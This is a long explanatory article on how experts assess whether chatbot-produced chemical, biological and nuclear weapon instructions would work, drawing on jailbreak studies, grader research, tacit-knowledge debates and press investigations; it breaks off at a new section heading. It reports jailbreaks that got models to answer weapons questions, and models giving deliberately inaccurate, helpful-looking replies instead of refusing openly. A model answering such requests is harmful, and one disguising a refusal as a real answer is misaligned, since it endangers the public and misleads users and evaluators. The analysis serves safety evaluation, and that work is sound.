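# Expert checks on whether AI-generated dangerous instructions would work

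## What it means to say that dangerous instructions would work

Companies that build chatbots train them to refuse requests for help with weapons, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the chatbots sometimes comply anyway. Company staff, hired specialists, academics and journalists look for these weaknesses by deliberately trying to make AI systems produce harmful output, a practice called red-teaming. A red-teamer who succeeds gets text that looks like instructions for a weapon. Somebody then has to decide whether the instructions would work, often by showing them to an expert.

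A red-teamer usually cannot tell whether dangerous instructions would work. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, from early 2026, describes a typical case. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, showed a reporter an app that got older Google and Anthropic models to produce what appeared to be step-by-step instructions for biological weapons. The reporter, who is not a biologist, could not check them. Google could not verify them either because it had not seen the research, and its spokesperson said that someone with a CBRN background needed to assess the prompts and responses. CivAI's other co-founder, Siddharth Hiregowdara, said that independent biology and virology experts had already reviewed the steps and found them "by and large correct".

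According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), even most expert red-teamers know too little about biological risk to judge how harmful an output is, and most biologists have no experience getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI pairs the two for its most sophisticated tests.

### Seven claims inside "it works"

"By and large correct" is a weaker statement than "this would work", and "this would work" can itself mean several things. From the weakest to the strongest, a speaker may be claiming that:

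1. the model answered the request;
2. the answer is detailed;
3. each step is correct, taken by itself;
4. the steps form a working whole, with nothing essential missing and everything in a usable order;
5. a stated kind of person, with stated resources, could carry the instructions through to the intended result (their feasibility);
6. that person would achieve more with the AI system than with the sources they would otherwise use (the uplift);
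7. harm would follow, because someone would go through with it and nothing would stop them.

Most published numbers concern the first claim. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports a test with a single jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have stopped. Two freely downloadable OpenAI models answered 243 of 250 harmful questions, or 97.2%. GPT-5-mini answered 49% of the time, and GPT-5, then the company's flagship, refused in all 20 tests. These figures are compliance rates, which measure the share of harmful requests that a model answers, whether or not the answers are correct. A developer has good reason to care about this measure of its safeguards even if every answer is nonsense, since the model should have refused. But the rate would be 97.2% even if none of the 243 answers contained a usable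 recipe.

Counting successful answers is also difficult. Early studies counted a reply as a success if it did not open with a stock refusal phrase, but as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out, a reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) discarded a few replies in which the model had mistaken the name of a bacterium for Brussels sprouts and written about the vegetable. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same 900 answers to eight automated graders, which are language models that score another model's output. None of the graders was assigned to establish whether an answer would work, and the compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on the grader.

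Detail makes an answer more persuasive, and language models can produce it easily. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues collected 154 replies in which a model had chosen to give a deliberately inaccurate answer that looked helpful rather than refuse openly. Five existing automated methods labelled between 57.1% and 95.5% of these replies successful jailbreaks, and the researchers' own stricter method still labelled 42.2% successful. The researchers did not check each reply for errors, so a few may have been accurate. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found through manual analysis that a widely used method with GPT-4 as the grader overstated jailbreak success by 27% on average. A lay reader who finds a long, confident, well-formatted answer frightening is probably responding to the same surface features as these automated methods.

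Readers easily miss that instructions can be correct at every step and still fail as a whole. Suppose someone asks a model how to set up a program on a server. The answer lists a dozen real, correctly spelled commands, each with an accurate note on what it does. But the third command needs a package that the user doesn't install until the ninth, and the fifth refers to a setting that no earlier command defines. The procedure will fail at the third command, even though the answer is detailed and a reader who checks each line against the manual will find no errors.

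Wu and colleagues tested whether graders detect steps that are in the wrong order. They took 137 everyday how-to procedures from the website wikiHow and rearranged the steps so that at least one came before something it depended on, without changing the wording. Nearly all the procedures had passed under StrongREJECT, an established scoring rubric, in their original order, and only 1.5% of those failed after the steps were rearranged. Order matters for many jailbreak answers, since about 40% of the 807 that the team sampled from five public jailbreak datasets consisted of sequential steps.

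The NBC transcripts are a similar case. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, read ten answers about biological weapons from one of the two models behind the 97.2% figure. According to NBC News, the individual steps often appeared correct but seemed to come from different sources and would be unlikely to work as a complete set. The compliance rate and this assessment can both be true, but a headline that reports only the rate omits the more informative finding.

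Wu and colleagues re-scored answers that earlier work had counted as successful jailbreaks, requiring them to be relevant, factually correct, properly ordered and complete enough to use. On three of four public benchmarks, between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers failed. A language model with web search did the re-scoring, so the range is a rough estimate of how often such answers fall short and does not replace a specialist's judgment.

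Whether instructions are feasible depends on who follows them. An experienced administrator would read the error message at the third command, install the missing package and carry on, while a beginner might give up. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai who once worked at a Defense Department laboratory, asked whether a do-it-yourself person could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together. He was more worried about experienced people using AI. Part of the difference between experienced people and beginners is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

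Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is what people achieve without the AI system, usually with internet search alone. Without a baseline, a frightening result can mean very little. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of an early exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The organisers concluded that the technology would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but no group of students had tried the same task with a search engine. A completely correct answer can give no uplift if ten minutes of searching would have turned up the same information. Developers often make this argument when responding to alarming transcripts. Google, for example, told The New York Times that its biology experts had judged a set of Gemini chats to contain publicly available information and to be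 harmless.

Instructions can fail as a working whole and still give uplift. A scientist in the Midwest, who spoke anonymously to The New York Times, had obtained 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus from Google's Deep Research tool. He said the text was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. That is plausible if the reader can fix the mistakes, and much less so otherwise. Finding an error therefore shows that the instructions fail as written, but not that they are useless.

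Even instructions that would work are several steps away from causing harm. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain that runs from an intention to an idea, biological data, a live agent, culturing and testing, and finally releasing the agent. Information belongs to the early part of this chain. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, recounts that OpenAI took a similar view when it released GPT-4 in 2023, listing information as only one of the "ingredients" that someone seeking a weapon needs.

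Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The New York Times that a biologist could fairly easily adapt one of Claude's answers to harm people. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic disagreed, contrasting "plausible-sounding text" with what someone would need to act. It is hard to know how far the two differ, because Esvelt was talking about a trained biologist and Sanderford did not say whom she had in mind.

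### Who the experts are

Months before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave access to people with backgrounds in chemical weapons, nuclear warhead verification and related fields. This was an early and unusually public use of weapons specialists to test a model. One of them, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Gaulkin she had spent about ten hours on it, mostly with a version that lacked the safety training. Neither OpenAI nor the experts Gaulkin contacted would describe the tests in detail. The people who do this work now come from four main backgrounds, and their knowledge can differ considerably.

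Former weapons inspectors and defence-laboratory scientists have the closest view of how weapons programmes succeed or stall. Jens Kuhn, a biological weapons specialist who once worked at a top-security American laboratory, told The New York Times that for experienced actors, turning a virus into a weapon is often a bigger problem than making the virus. A reader without that background might study the laboratory steps closely and skim the logistics. Such careers teach less about how a lone beginner would fare, because government scientists work mostly with trained people.

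Academics know the organism or the technique, and often know current laboratory practice better than someone who left a weapons programme long ago. They can say whether a protocol resembles one their own group would follow. Few have a professional reason to think about delivery or evading detection. An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before release, and he said it had answered questions he had not thought to ask.

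Ackerman and colleagues, who work at two contracting firms, asked 15 experts to rate answers on three separate scales. Some of the experts had doctoral-level training in microbiology or a neighbouring science, some came from biosecurity and biodefence, and some knew about covert operations by terrorists and states. They rated each answer for accuracy, for completeness regardless of accuracy, and for the hazard to the public if the answer became available. A single judgement of "yes, this would work" would combine several of these qualities. However, each rating applied to one answer about one task, not to a whole plan.

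Only a developer's own staff can see the model without its safeguards, its earlier versions, and the full record of a test. An outside expert often has only a transcript that somebody else selected. But staff members work for the company whose product they are judging.

In the accounts above, none of the experts had carried out the instructions. The best-known demonstration didn't go that far either. In 2023 someone brought a box of test tubes to a White House meeting, holding the components of a dangerous pathogen that a chatbot had helped to identify. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande carried the container and said the chatbot had given him the recipe. The New York Times reports that Esvelt questioned ChatGPT and filled the tubes, and that a colleague took them to the meeting. In both accounts the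 components were unassembled, so the box was evidence that a person could obtain them, but whether the assembly instructions worked remained a matter of expert opinion.

### Independent of whom?

Reports like to call their experts independent, and the word can refer to the developer, to the tester or to the other reviewers.

An AI company had hired Relman from outside its staff, and a confidentiality agreement stopped him from naming the chatbot. Esvelt has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Money and contracts affect what the public hears, even though they do not make a judgement wrong and did not lead either expert to offer reassurance. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher, told Gaulkin that internal testing can create pressure to "shove things under the rug".

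Reviewers can be independent of an AI's developer without being independent of the tester. CivAI's reviewers may have had no tie to Google or Anthropic, but CivAI consulted them about its own demonstration, which it was showing to officials in Washington to make them take AI more seriously. TIME got their verdict from CivAI's co-founder. Esvelt wrote the prompts for his transcripts and also judged the answers. The New York Times also shared the transcripts with seven experts in virology and biosecurity.

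Reviewers' judgments can also depend on one another. Agreement among seven people who read separately is stronger evidence than agreement among seven who heard the first one's opinion or learned the same assumptions in the same place. Whole studies can have the same problem. Peppin and colleagues compared four early studies of chatbots and biological attacks and found that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in three of them. Agreement among those three is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected teams would be.

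### Why software exploits are easier to check

Computer security has less need to rely on expert opinion, because testers can run an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. If a chatbot writes one, a tester can install the flawed program on a machine with no outside connection, run the exploit and see whether it gets in. If it fails, the tester can reset the machine and try again, and another laboratory can repeat the test. This shows whether the steps work together, but not whether a given person could use the code against a defended network or could have found something just as good elsewhere.

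Most CBRN instructions can't be tested in anything like the sealed machine. Following them to the end means making the weapon, so a successful trial would create the danger that the tester wants to prevent, and in many cases it would also be a crime. Nobody can test a release on the public either. Running the server instructions exposes a mistake as soon as someone types the third command, but a mistake in a weapons recipe can go unnoticed unless a reader with the right background spots it.

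Testers can safely try some parts of the instructions by checking a published fact, repeating a calculation, or asking people to attempt a proxy task, which is a harmless task that needs similar skills to the dangerous one. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was investing in laboratory studies of this kind with novices. How much success at a proxy task shows about the dangerous task depends on how similar the two are, which an expert again has to judge. OpenAI conceded that its assessments of biological capability rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from knowledge to a weapon.

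## What an expert can and cannot tell from reading instructions

An expert who cannot carry out a set of weapons instructions has to estimate from the text what would happen if somebody did. Experts can often spot a false statement or a missing stage by reading. They find it harder to judge the combined effect of many small chances of failure, and harder still to imagine how somebody who knows less would do the work.

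### How small errors add up

Suppose a procedure has twelve steps, each with an independent 95% chance of succeeding. The procedure works only if every step does, so its chance of working is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%. An expert could correctly judge each step very likely to work even though the whole procedure would fail almost half the time. CivAI's co-founder relayed his reviewers' verdict of "by and large correct", which would be a fair description of such a procedure.

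The chance that the whole procedure works is very sensitive to the success rate of each step. If each step works 99% of the time, the procedure works 89% of the time, but if each step works 90% of the time, the procedure works only 28% of the time. A reader would struggle to tell a 90% step from a 99% step on the page.

Users also fix problems as they go. If a user catches and repairs half of the failures, the chance of getting stuck at any step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the whole procedure works 74% of the time. The instructions are the same in both cases, so an expert's judgment that they "would work" is incomplete unless the expert also says how much the user is assumed to be able to repair.

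Retries help a great deal if failures are due to chance. A user who can see that a step has failed and repeats it once cuts the failure rate per step to 0.25%, which raises the total to 97%. But if the instruction itself is wrong, the step fails the same way every time. If half of the failures were of this kind, no number of retries would raise the total above 74%. Retries also take time. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the George Mason University scholar, who has interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, says that a failed step can waste weeks or months of work. She also describes scientists who fail repeatedly while doing what they believe is the same thing, then succeed without knowing why.

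The 54% figure depends on the steps failing independently, but real steps often share causes of failure, such as poor equipment or a misunderstanding that the user carries from one stage to the next. If failures cluster in the same attempts, complete success becomes more likely. The chance rises to 95% if the steps all fail together or not at all, and drops to 40% if no attempt ever fails at more than one step. So even an expert who knew that every step was 95% reliable could only place the overall chance between 40% and 95%. Clustering seems more realistic than independence, so 54% is probably a bit pessimistic for a single attempt. Clustering also makes retries less useful, because the shared cause is still there the second time.

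### How much one approval is worth

Experts sometimes approve instructions that would fail, and the more often they do, the less useful their approval is. In an invented example, 20% of 1,000 detailed answers would work for a specified kind of user. An expert approves 90% of the answers that would work and 30% of those that would not. That makes 180 correct approvals and 240 mistaken ones, so about 43% of the approved answers would work. This is more than double the original 20%, but an approved answer is still more likely to fail than to work.

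| Invented example | Would work | Would fail | Share that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One expert approves | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Two independent experts approve | 162 | 72 | 69% |
| Two experts with shared errors approve | 162 | 144 | 53% |

A second expert with the same error rates raises the figure to 69% if the two experts' mistakes are independent. Most of that gain disappears if the two learned the same assumptions and the second approves 60% of the bad answers that fooled the first, instead of 30% (last row). If the second expert always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 43%, and adding more experts who think the same way doesn't change it.

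If an expert approved only 10% of the bad answers, that expert's approval alone would mean a 69% chance that an answer would work, as much as two approvals at the original error rates. The share of all answers that would work matters just as much. At the original error rates, a single approval means a 14% chance if only one answer in twenty would work, and a 75% chance if half of them would. Nobody knows the real share for weapons instructions from chatbots, and it changes with how the tester picked the transcripts. A rejection is stronger evidence than an approval in this example, since only 20 of the 580 rejected answers, about 3%, would have worked.

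Nobody can directly test the assumption that experts approve 30% of the failures, because measuring that rate for weapons recipes would require making weapons. Researchers have studied similar judgements in fields where someone could legally do the work afterwards.

### When somebody does carry it out

In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked 138 expert cancer researchers to forecast whether other laboratories would get the same results when repeating published mouse experiments. On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect. None of the five repeats with results at the time succeeded. Overall, the experts would have been more accurate if they had answered 50% every time.

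The more confident forecasters were, the worse they did. Specialists in an experiment's topic did slightly worse than the other experts, though that difference could be due to chance. Researchers with stronger publication records did better. Of the forecasts that leaned one way or the other on statistical significance, about four in five leaned the wrong way. Polling more of these experts would therefore have produced a larger majority for the same mistake, which is the problem in the last row of the table.

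All five repeat experiments failed, which made them a harsh test for experts who tend to be optimistic. The same experts might have predicted five successes well. Critics also disputed whether some of the repeats followed the originals closely enough. Still, Benjamin and colleagues offer an explanation that also applies to weapons instructions: the experts underestimated how hard it is to repeat someone else's method.

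Readers also miss errors that were planted deliberately. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*. More than 400 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine errors. A reviewer may stop looking after finding enough to reject a paper, so a reader who had to list every fault would probably do better.

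Text from a language model may be especially easy to overrate. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out one research idea each on language-processing software, which took them an average of 103 hours. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had generated the other 24. Reviewers who read only the ideas scored the likely effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.0 out of 10 and the human ideas at 4.8. Different reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The score for the AI ideas fell to 4.1, while the score for the human ideas stayed at 4.8.

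The gap between the finished projects could be chance, but the much larger drop in ratings for the AI ideas almost certainly was not. A research idea is less specific than a set of instructions, and newer models may produce better ideas. Still, experienced readers, working in their own field and with no reason to be alarmed or reassured, gave the AI's text credit that it lost once someone tried to use it.

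### Filling gaps without noticing

Published methods leave out details even when the scientists who wrote them want others to succeed. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but managed only 50. Some of the obstacles were missing statistics, not laboratory technique, but the teams were professionals and could ask the original scientists for help.

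An expert reading an incomplete procedure will often fill in the missing part automatically. The administrator from the server example would install the missing package without thinking of it as a correction, and might do the same in his head while reading. He would then honestly report that the instructions work, because they do work for him.

Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet bioweapons scientist whether a terrorist group could produce such a weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to describe the work from beginning to end. At each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know, or a kind of expertise that one person could not have, and by the end he had decided that it was not so simple. She told Hear This Idea that former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

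This is her own recollection, and she has long argued that biological weapons are difficult to make. An interviewer who raises one obstacle after another may also make a person too pessimistic. Still, the exercise suggests a simple way to improve any expert check. For each stage, the reviewer can list what the user would need to know or own that the text does not provide. The verdict then changes from "it would work" to "it would work for someone who already has these skills", which another expert can dispute.

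Gap-filling is also an error that specialists share. Two virologists with the same training will supply the same missing step, so a second virologist adds little protection against it. Someone who teaches beginners might add more, having seen where beginners get stuck.

Experts can also disbelieve a true result because they lack a detail that nobody wrote down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley retells a case associated with Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how skills pass between laboratories. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists could not match, and some in the West suspected that the Soviets had made the numbers up. After the Soviet Union fell, a visitor from there showed a British laboratory how the Soviet team had made the measurements. The sapphire hung from a greased thread, and the Soviet team used oil from human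 skin on it, where the Westerners had used animal grease. The British needed about a year of practice to match the results.

### Is practice the main barrier?

The sapphire story is part of a long argument about tacit knowledge. Collins, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of biological weapons, have all documented skilled people failing with good written instructions. Vogel studied the New York laboratory that synthesised poliovirus in the early 2000s. A postdoctoral researcher from Belgium spent about a year there learning a preparation technique that textbooks describe. He eventually mastered it but could not make it work back in Belgium, and his New York hosts suspected a difference in the water.

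Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, reviewed this research and argued that policymakers had ignored it. They searched several influential reports on biosecurity and synthetic biology and found the term "tacit knowledge" in none of them. In their view, the reports focused on access to materials and published research, although much of the difficulty lies in skills that people learn by working in teams.

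Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the argument to chatbots in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main historical example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that designed it sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there still needed five years to produce the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took years of further testing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a chatbot's instructions have the same limits as those protocols, and that a novice also can't tell when the chatbot is wrong.

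People on this side of the argument often point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. For their study *Aum Shinrikyo*, Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult about its weapons programmes. The cult also tried repeatedly to make biological weapons. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an account of the study's launch, contamination spoiled its cultures and its dispersal equipment failed. The lead biologist had trained in virology but was working with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the study, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while an appropriately trained person making a chemical weapon can follow the recipe.

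Aum is good evidence that money and scientific training are not enough to make a biological weapon. It is weaker evidence that practical skill was the missing ingredient, because so much else went wrong. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, and brushes with the police made them shelve the work several times. The case is also evidence against any general claim about tacit knowledge, because the same organisation, with the same managers, killed 20 people with a chemical agent. An expert's warning that "recipes are never enough" should therefore carry more weight for a bacterium than for a chemical.

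Brent and McKelvey (2025) give the most direct reply in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper. They think safety assessments are falsely reassuring because they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their first example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb without formal expertise. They then identify "elements of success" in technical projects that a language model can put into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

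Danzig already allowed that chemistry can be done from a recipe, so the Norwegian case does not contradict him. The poliovirus dialogues are more relevant, but there again experts read a model's answers and found them correct, which shows that the models could describe the procedure. Vogel's postdoc also had a good description, along with a year of personal instruction. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add that recovering a virus is an early stage, and that producing, stabilising and spreading it require other skills.

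A better challenge to her position comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio about troubleshooting virology work in a laboratory. People usually learn how to do this through practical lab work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within about a year the company's Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts, who answered questions in their own specialities, to scoring comfortably above them.

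If a language model can beat specialists at troubleshooting, much of the knowledge involved can probably be put into words. But a test covers only the knowledge that someone has managed to express, so it leaves out manual skill. The model also learns from each question that something has gone wrong, whereas a novice at a bench has to notice the problem first and then describe it well enough to get useful advice.

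The 2023 paper *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* helps narrow the disagreement by separating three kinds of tacit knowledge: "somatic" knowledge, such as the feel of a pipette; "weak" knowledge, meaning adjustments that people could have written down but didn't; and "communal" knowledge, which comes from combining several specialities. It suggests that AI assistants would do little to lower the somatic barrier but could lower the other two. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can make some tacit knowledge explicit, but she disagrees about communal knowledge. She thinks it belongs to a team that has worked together and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. A model has plenty of communal knowledge if that mainly means breadth, but a lone user cannot get it from a chatbot if it consists of a group's shared habits.

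Both sides have reason to want laboratory evidence, but there was little in 2025. In a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, eight people did basic laboratory tasks surprisingly well whether or not they had Claude. The company was also co-sponsoring a larger laboratory trial with non-experts.

A transcript is fixed, but its user can go back to the chatbot when something fails. In the twelve-step example, help with half of the failures raised the chance of completing every step from 54% to 74%, and an expert who judges only the first answer will miss that gain. The expert may also know less than the model on some points. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that new models could write technical instructions better than plans by experts with doctorates, and could find information that experts struggled to find online, though how useful this was to novices remained uncertain. An expert therefore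 cannot assume that an unfamiliar claim is wrong, and has to look it up.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, American weapons designers also had to judge an untested design. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory wanted to know whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. In 1964 it gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only unclassified literature and technical support. The National Security Archive (2025) has published several declassified records of the project.

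To keep the judges from helping by accident, the organisers allowed the physicists to communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. An expert's reaction to a design can give away information about it even if the expert says nothing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that the rule prevented leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

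The team finished a design in December 1966, after three person-years of work, and it went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The physicists learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank told them the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

Nobody built the weapon the team designed. The team assumed a reactor, processing plants and several hundred staff, at a typical cost of $60 million plus about $10 million a year, but these existed only on paper. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, describes the report as an official finding that essentially no secrets remained in designing nuclear weapons. That finding concerns design, not construction, and Frank told officials that most technical people thought knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer than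 a set of blueprints.

This expert confirmation was unusually strong because Frank had helped to develop a missile warhead, and his laboratory could compare a paper design with weapons it had exploded. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that biology has no equivalent authority, because the United States ended its bioweapons programme in 1969 and the Soviet one closed in the early 1990s. Yet outsiders must take even the nuclear verdict on trust, since the government still withholds the conclusions about whether the design was practicable.

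The project also did not establish how many other people could have done the same. Two reviewers of the experiment noted that the team had chosen the more sophisticated of two possible designs partly because it was the more interesting problem, while a real government might have cared more about speed. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested they would not. He said that Livermore selected its staff strictly and that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

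## Press investigations that asked experts to check chatbot answers

Journalists who get dangerous-looking text out of a chatbot can rarely judge it themselves, so some have asked specialists to read it. TechCrunch did this in 2024 with instructions for a bomb, and NBC News and The New York Times did it later with answers about biological weapons. TIME reported an expert verdict that the makers of a demonstration had obtained. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, published a 2026 study in which Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, had its own staff check answers from several models.

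| Investigation | Who checked | What they read | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch, September 2024 | Darrell Taulbee, a retired University of Kentucky researcher | ChatGPT's instructions for a fertiliser bomb | Largely accurate |
| NBC News, October 2025 | Stef Batalis of Georgetown University | Ten answers from one model | Steps often looked correct but were unlikely to work as a set |
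| TIME, early 2026 | Unnamed biology and virology experts, according to the nonprofit CivAI | The steps in CivAI's demonstration | "By and large correct" |
| The New York Times, April 2026 | Seven experts in virology and biosecurity | More than a dozen conversations | Mixed |
| GNET (Alice's study), 2026 | Alice's own chemists and biologists | Conversations with several models | Some answers were highly unsafe and actionable |

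NBC News and The New York Times did not publish the questions they asked their reviewers. This makes the verdicts harder to interpret, because an expert could give different answers to "Is this accurate?", "Would this work?" and "Does this worry you?" about the same page.

### A bomb recipe with one reader

An artist and hacker known as Amadon got ChatGPT to explain how to make a fertiliser bomb. *Hacker Bypasses ChatGPT’s Security to Generate Explosive Device Instructions* (Apostol, 2024) reports that Taulbee found the instructions largely accurate.

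Taulbee had unusually relevant experience, having worked with the US Department of Homeland Security to make fertiliser less dangerous. He could also compare the text with real cases, such as the 1995 fertiliser bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and showed that the general design can work. His approval is therefore probably stronger evidence than the same words from a virologist assessing a new plan for an outbreak, who would have no such example. But "largely" allows for some errors, and one wrong detail may be harmless or may stop the bomb from working.

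GZERO Media's *An explosive ChatGPT hack* reports that OpenAI did not comment on TechCrunch's story. When GZERO asked ChatGPT directly about explosives, the chatbot refused to answer. The story therefore can't be checked by asking directly, and the public has to rely on Amadon's conversation and Taulbee's opinion of it.

### Ten answers out of hundreds

NBC News reported how often its jailbreak worked on each of four OpenAI models. It worked 97.2% of the time on the two downloadable models and 93% of the time on o4-mini, an older model that some ChatGPT users still preferred. The answers covered explosives, chemical agents, nuclear bombs and biological weapons. Batalis read ten answers about biological weapons, all from gpt-oss-120b, one of the downloadable models. NBC therefore measured compliance on hundreds of answers but had an expert check only ten for accuracy, and it cited no expert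 opinion on whether the explosives, chemical or nuclear answers were right.

Ten answers are too few to show that a model's instructions rarely work. Even if NBC had picked the ten at random and Batalis had judged them all unworkable, up to about a quarter of the model's answers on this subject could still work, at 95% confidence. If a share *p* of those answers would work, the chance that ten random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)^10, which is 35% when *p* is 10% and falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 26%. NBC does not say how it chose the answers, and it reports Batalis's general opinion, not a score for each answer.

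The upper limit falls slowly as the expert reads more:

| Random answers read, all of which would fail | Highest share of working answers still plausible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Few newsrooms could ask a specialist to read 299 long technical answers, but reading 30 might be possible and would bring the limit below one in ten.

These limits also assume that the expert never rejects an answer that would work. If Batalis wrongly rejected one in ten working answers, the 26% limit would rise to 29%, and if she rejected half of them, it would rise to 52%. A careful expert's mistakes would therefore probably matter less than the small sample.

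Batalis's explanation is more informative than the number of answers she read. She thought the model had combined incompatible steps from different sources. A model that does this in several answers will probably do it again, so her criticism may well apply to answers she did not see. It may not apply to another model, or to a chemical recipe that the model can copy whole from one published source.

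NBC also tried the jailbreak on the latest versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, and all of them declined to answer questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The test therefore does not show what these models would have written if another jailbreak had worked.

### Transcripts chosen by worried scientists

The conversations in The New York Times came from scientists who test chatbots, some of them for AI companies. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer, shared several but held back others that he thought too dangerous. The seven outside reviewers therefore saw neither a random sample nor the worst cases, so the calculation for NBC's ten answers cannot be applied to these conversations.

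Testers who search for an impressive answer will often find one. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers would work, a tester who collects 200 answers has an 87% chance of getting at least one that does. The New York Times does not report how many conversations the scientists had in order to get the ones they shared. A single working answer could be enough for an attacker with the expertise to recognise it, but a novice would have no good way of telling which of the 200 answers would work.

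The New York Times does not quote any of its reviewers saying plainly that a set of instructions would work. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a former government laboratory scientist, said that the chats about logistics could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert, doubted that an amateur could build a virus. Other reviewers cited published research on what AI models can do.

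These comments are mixed partly because the experts were talking about different things. Hanke was judging ideas for an attack, Kuhn was thinking of trained people, and Palacios was thinking of amateurs, so all three could be right. A newspaper would have to ask its experts the same question about the same transcript and the same kind of user to find out whether they disagreed.

Readers could see no outside check on some of the most alarming material. David Relman, who could not name the chatbot he had tested, also asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen. He said the company added some safeguards after his test, though he thought them insufficient. The added safeguards suggest that the company took his report seriously, but they don't show that it believed the plan would have worked. The newspaper's staff also used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss details of a lethal virus,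 and the article quotes no expert on whether those details were right.

The New York Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, a claim OpenAI denies. The lawsuit gives the newspaper an interest in OpenAI's reputation, so consulting people outside the paper was a sensible precaution.

CivAI's demonstration had a similar selection problem, because CivAI chose what to show TIME. Its co-founder Lucas Hansen also gave States Newsroom a private demonstration, using a jailbroken version of Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet, so the two news reports are not independent findings. Hansen said CivAI keeps the example private to avoid inspiring an attacker, but this also stops other experts from checking it.

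### A safety company checks its own findings

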